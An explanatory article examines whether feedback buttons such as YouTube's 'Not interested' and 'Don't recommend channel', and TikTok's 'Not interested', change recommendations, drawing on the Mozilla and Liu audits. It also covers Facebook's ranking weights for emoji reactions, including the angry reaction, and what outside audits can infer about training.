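Mozilla paired each rejected video with every recommendation that followed it. If someone rejects a video that casts doubt on vaccines and YouTube then recommends a cat video, a music video and another video against vaccines, that makes three pairs. The last pair is a "bad recommendation" because the two videos are too similar.

Twenty-four graduate students at the University of Exeter judged 44,434 pairs. They followed a written policy that listed several kinds of similarity, such as the same subject or the same political opinion. They could watch the videos if they were unsure from the titles and thumbnails. They marked 22% of the pairs as bad, 75% as acceptable and 3% as unclear.

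To cover the rest of the 163 million pairs, Mozilla trained a model on the students' answers. It compared the two videos' titles, descriptions and transcripts, checked whether they came from the same channel, and returned a probability that they were similar. Mozilla found the model too inaccurate to measure the subtle differences between groups, so the main results use only the pairs that students judged. The share of bad recommendations that a control prevented is:

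prevented = 1 − (bad rate with the control / bad rate in the control group)

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The bad rates come from Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022), and the last column comes from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*. The rounded rates give 44% for the channel control (1 − 22/39), so Mozilla presumably calculated its 43% from unrounded rates.

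The 39% is a share of video pairs, though Tubefilter describes it as a share of participants. Similar pairs were heavily overrepresented in this sample because Mozilla mostly gave the students pairs with a wide range of predicted similarity. Across all of the control group's pairs, the model's estimate of the bad rate was only about 2.3%. If the buttons reduced that rate by the same percentages, "Don't recommend channel" would cut bad pairs from 23 in every 1,000 to 13, and "Dislike" would cut them to 20.

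Even 2.3% can be noticeable, because each new recommendation forms a pair with every video the person has rejected. If someone has rejected ten unrelated videos, 23% of their recommendations could resemble one of them.

### What users believed

Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports a survey of 2,757 people who had installed the RegretsReporter extension, asking about a time they had tried to control their recommendations. Of those who mentioned using YouTube's controls, 39.3% thought the controls had changed nothing, 27.6% had noticed a change and 23.0% described mixed results. Mozilla's headline finding, that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations "at all", fits only the first group. The sample probably also leaned towards people with complaints, since they had chosen to install an extension with that name.

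Some of those with mixed results said that unwanted videos disappeared and then gradually returned. Others said that a rejected channel stopped appearing, but YouTube recommended nearly identical videos from other channels.

Many respondents also tried to steer their recommendations by changing how they watched. Some opened a separate account for certain videos. Others avoided videos they wanted to see because they feared getting too many similar recommendations. A learner that treats watching as a sign of interest will underestimate how much the avoided videos interest these people.

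Other users don't know the buttons exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 US adults and estimated that 44% of adult YouTube users in the country didn't know about "Not interested" and about 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla's more visible button helped. Excluding the heaviest users of feedback, volunteers who had the button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for those without it.

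### YouTube's reply

YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez told Android Central that viewers can block a particular video or channel, but that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers (*Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*). Mezha.Media reports that she called this behaviour intentional. She also said that Mozilla's study didn't account for how YouTube's systems work.

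The reply has some merit, particularly for "Dislike". Someone who dislikes a botched recipe video may love cooking videos. Mozilla's volunteers had pressed a button labelled "Stop Recommending", which for one group sent YouTube only a dislike. The 12% therefore shows that a dislike is a poor way to ask for fewer similar videos, but not that YouTube misunderstood people who pressed its own thumbs-down. Mozilla acknowledges that YouTube didn't explicitly recommend disliking videos for this purpose. YouTube did recommend "Not interested", but that option prevented no more unwanted recommendations than "Dislike" did.

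The "Don't recommend channel" button allows a more direct test because its label is specific. In the control group, about 0.4% of the recommendations that followed a rejection came from the rejected video's own channel. With the button, the figure was about 0.1%. The button therefore removed roughly three quarters of these recommendations, while a complete block would have removed them all. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, Ricks and McCrosky note that some people may have watched the channel again, but they doubt that this explains every case.

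Although the same control removed less of the channel than its label implied, it also reduced similar videos from other channels, which the label didn't mention. It did this better than the other three controls. YouTube may have treated the press as general negative feedback, or people may have clicked on fewer such videos once the channel had mostly gone.

### Pressing the button repeatedly

In August 2022, two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data, Liu and colleagues ran an audit with automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, for up to 30 minutes each. It then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic, using the same method each time. Accounts that used "Not interested" searched the home page for a video from a list of channels on the topic, rejected the first one they found and reloaded the page.

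The table shows the share of the top ten home page recommendations that were on the topic, before and after these attempts:

| Topic | Not interested, before | After | Don't recommend channel, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 18% | 0% | 28% | 10% |
| Antitheism | 42% | 2% | 44% | 22% |
| Political left | 28% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Political right | 26% | 2% | 36% | 24% |

"Not interested" removed an average of 88% of these recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. Accounts that only reloaded the home page saw no significant change. After "Don't recommend channel", almost everything left on the topic came from channels the account hadn't rejected, as people would expect from the label. "Not interested" also removed most of the channels the account had never rejected.

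Pressing "Not interested" repeatedly nearly removed right-wing videos from the home page. That is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of YouTube's reply, because those videos express a viewpoint. The samples were small, with five accounts for each combination of topic and method, so the fall from 26% to 2% means a drop from 13 recommendations to one. But "Not interested" produced a significant drop for all four topics.

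Differences in how the same button was used could explain why it prevented only 11% of bad recommendations in Mozilla's study. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and carried on using YouTube as usual. The automated accounts repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing in between. For example, a recommender might add one point to a topic's score for each video watched and subtract two for each "Not interested". After someone had watched 40 videos on a topic, its score would be 40. One press would lower it to 38, and 20 presses would lower it to 0. If the person also watched two more videos on the topic for every press, the score would never fall. YouTube has not published such a rule, but a similar one would explain both results.

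The effect of the controls also depends on where the recommendations appear. In Liu's audit, none of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla also found the controls slightly less effective there than on the home page. The playing video probably influences that list more than anything the user has rejected.

The evidence therefore suggests that YouTube used the signal but gave a single press less weight than users expected. Users can't tell from the labels "Not interested" and "Dislike" whether a press applies to a video, a channel or a subject, or how many presses it takes to change their recommendations.

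### TikTok in 2026

A later audit of TikTok found a similar pattern. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts, then varied how those accounts behaved. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The share was 84.4% lower for accounts that used the button than for those that kept watching, even though the accounts using the button had watched each cooking video before rejecting it.

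Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked better than skipping in 10 of them, and the two worked about equally well in the rest. TikTok uses skips as feedback without telling people, who may swipe past a video only because they are in a hurry. "Not interested" is harder to find because TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press.

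Some accounts later started watching the topic again. In 11 of the 15 trials where accounts had only skipped it, they then saw significantly more of it than accounts that went on skipping. This happened less often after "Not interested". Kaplan and colleagues call the topic's return a relapse, which is a fair word when someone is trying to stay away from betting videos and watches a few in a weak moment. But the same clicks could come from someone who has changed their mind about cooking, in which case the feed should bring the topic back.

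### Facebook's angry reaction

YouTube's buttons at least pushed recommendations in the direction people wanted, but on Facebook a sign of disapproval could raise a post's ranking. In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Drawing on internal documents, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported in the Washington Post that from 2017 the ranking system counted each of these reactions as five likes. Facebook reasoned that a reaction took more effort than a like, so the post must have made a stronger impression. Publicly, it said it weighted reactions only "a little more than likes".

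For every post it might show a user, Facebook predicts how likely various kinds of engagement are, and combines these predictions with many other factors into one score. The highest scores go to the top of the feed. A much simplified version, for every 1,000 people who see a post, is:

score = likes + w(love) × love reactions + w(angry) × angry reactions

Suppose a neighbour's holiday photo gets 50 likes and 2 loves. Another post, claiming that cooked rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge, gets 20 likes and 12 "angry" reactions from people who know the claim is false.

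| Period | Weight of love | Weight of angry | Holiday photo | Rice claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 80 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 58 | 68 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 53 | 38 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 54 | 20 |

Without the angry reactions, the rice claim would score 20 and rank below the photo in every period. When each angry reaction counts for five points, the 12 people who objected raise the claim's score to 80 and put it on top. If both reactions have the same weight, the false claim ranks first whenever that weight is above 3.

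Facebook's scoring gave love and angry reactions the same value and counted both as a wish to see more. Users were unlikely to guess this, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had encouraged people in a public reply to use the angry reaction for things they disliked. Writing an objection could help a post even more, because before the changes of September 2020 a one-word comment such as "yes" counted as 15 likes.

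A Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Employees proposed lower weights that year, but Facebook dropped a plan to apply them worldwide. One employee later wrote that caution had won out "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Love and anger therefore had the same effect on a post's rank.

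In 2020 further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5, and in September it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site didn't change. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these effects. The September changes also raised "love" and "sad" to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments, so the effects may not be due to the angry reaction's weight alone.

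Critics objected that the Post had overemphasized anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complains that the article turned to anger too quickly, although the weight applied to all five reactions. Reason (2021) points out that people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. At five points each, love would earn 55 billion points and anger about 2 billion. The criticism is fair about what Facebook was trying to promote. It matters less for how far a particular post spread, because angry reactions clustered on the posts that Facebook least wanted to spread.

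Since April 2019 Facebook has also had a way to demote posts that draw a disproportionate number of angry reactions, though it is unclear from the documents how Facebook used it. For more than a year, an angry reaction could therefore count both for and against a post. Demotion didn't always work, because scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, and such a post would still reach the top of the feed if its score were halved. In October 2021 Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever said that the angry reaction's weight was still zero and that the company was working to reduce the spread of content with too many angry reactions.

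### What outsiders can infer about training

The exact weights became public through leaked documents. Someone who watched only a Facebook feed might have noticed that infuriating posts ranked high, but could hardly have worked out that an angry reaction counted as much as five likes. Arguments in the comments could also have explained the ranking.

Experiments like Mozilla's randomly assign which signal each person's button sends, so a difference between groups is good evidence that the signal affected what people saw next. But it doesn't show how. YouTube might keep a list of blocked channels and apply it after ranking the videos. It might add the press to the user's history, which a fixed model takes as input. Or it might use the press as a training label and change the model itself. Only the last of these is training, but any of them could remove the same video from the same home page.

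Clicking "Not interested" also reduced recommendations from channels that Liu's accounts had never rejected, so the button must do more than add channels to a block list. But a fixed model that reads the user's history could produce this result as easily as a retrained one.

Presses of a button that has no visible effect on a feed may still train the model. If YouTube used every "Not interested" press to train a single model for all its users, the presses would also slightly change the recommendations in Mozilla's control group, and comparing the groups would cancel out that change. The 11% measures only the extra effect on the feeds of the people who sent the signal, so it is compatible with YouTube training on all of their presses or on none. Ricks and McCrosky write that they don't know how YouTube handles the feedback internally.

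Another weakness of audits with automated accounts is that a platform may treat these accounts differently from people. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly, and that a different measure could produce completely different findings. Data that the team obtained under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some of the audit's tests. An auditor who saw only the feed could have concluded that these buttons have little effect for any user.

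Such records can show whether a platform registered a button press, but not what a model learned from it. To find that out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the presses and compare the recommendations, which only the company can do.
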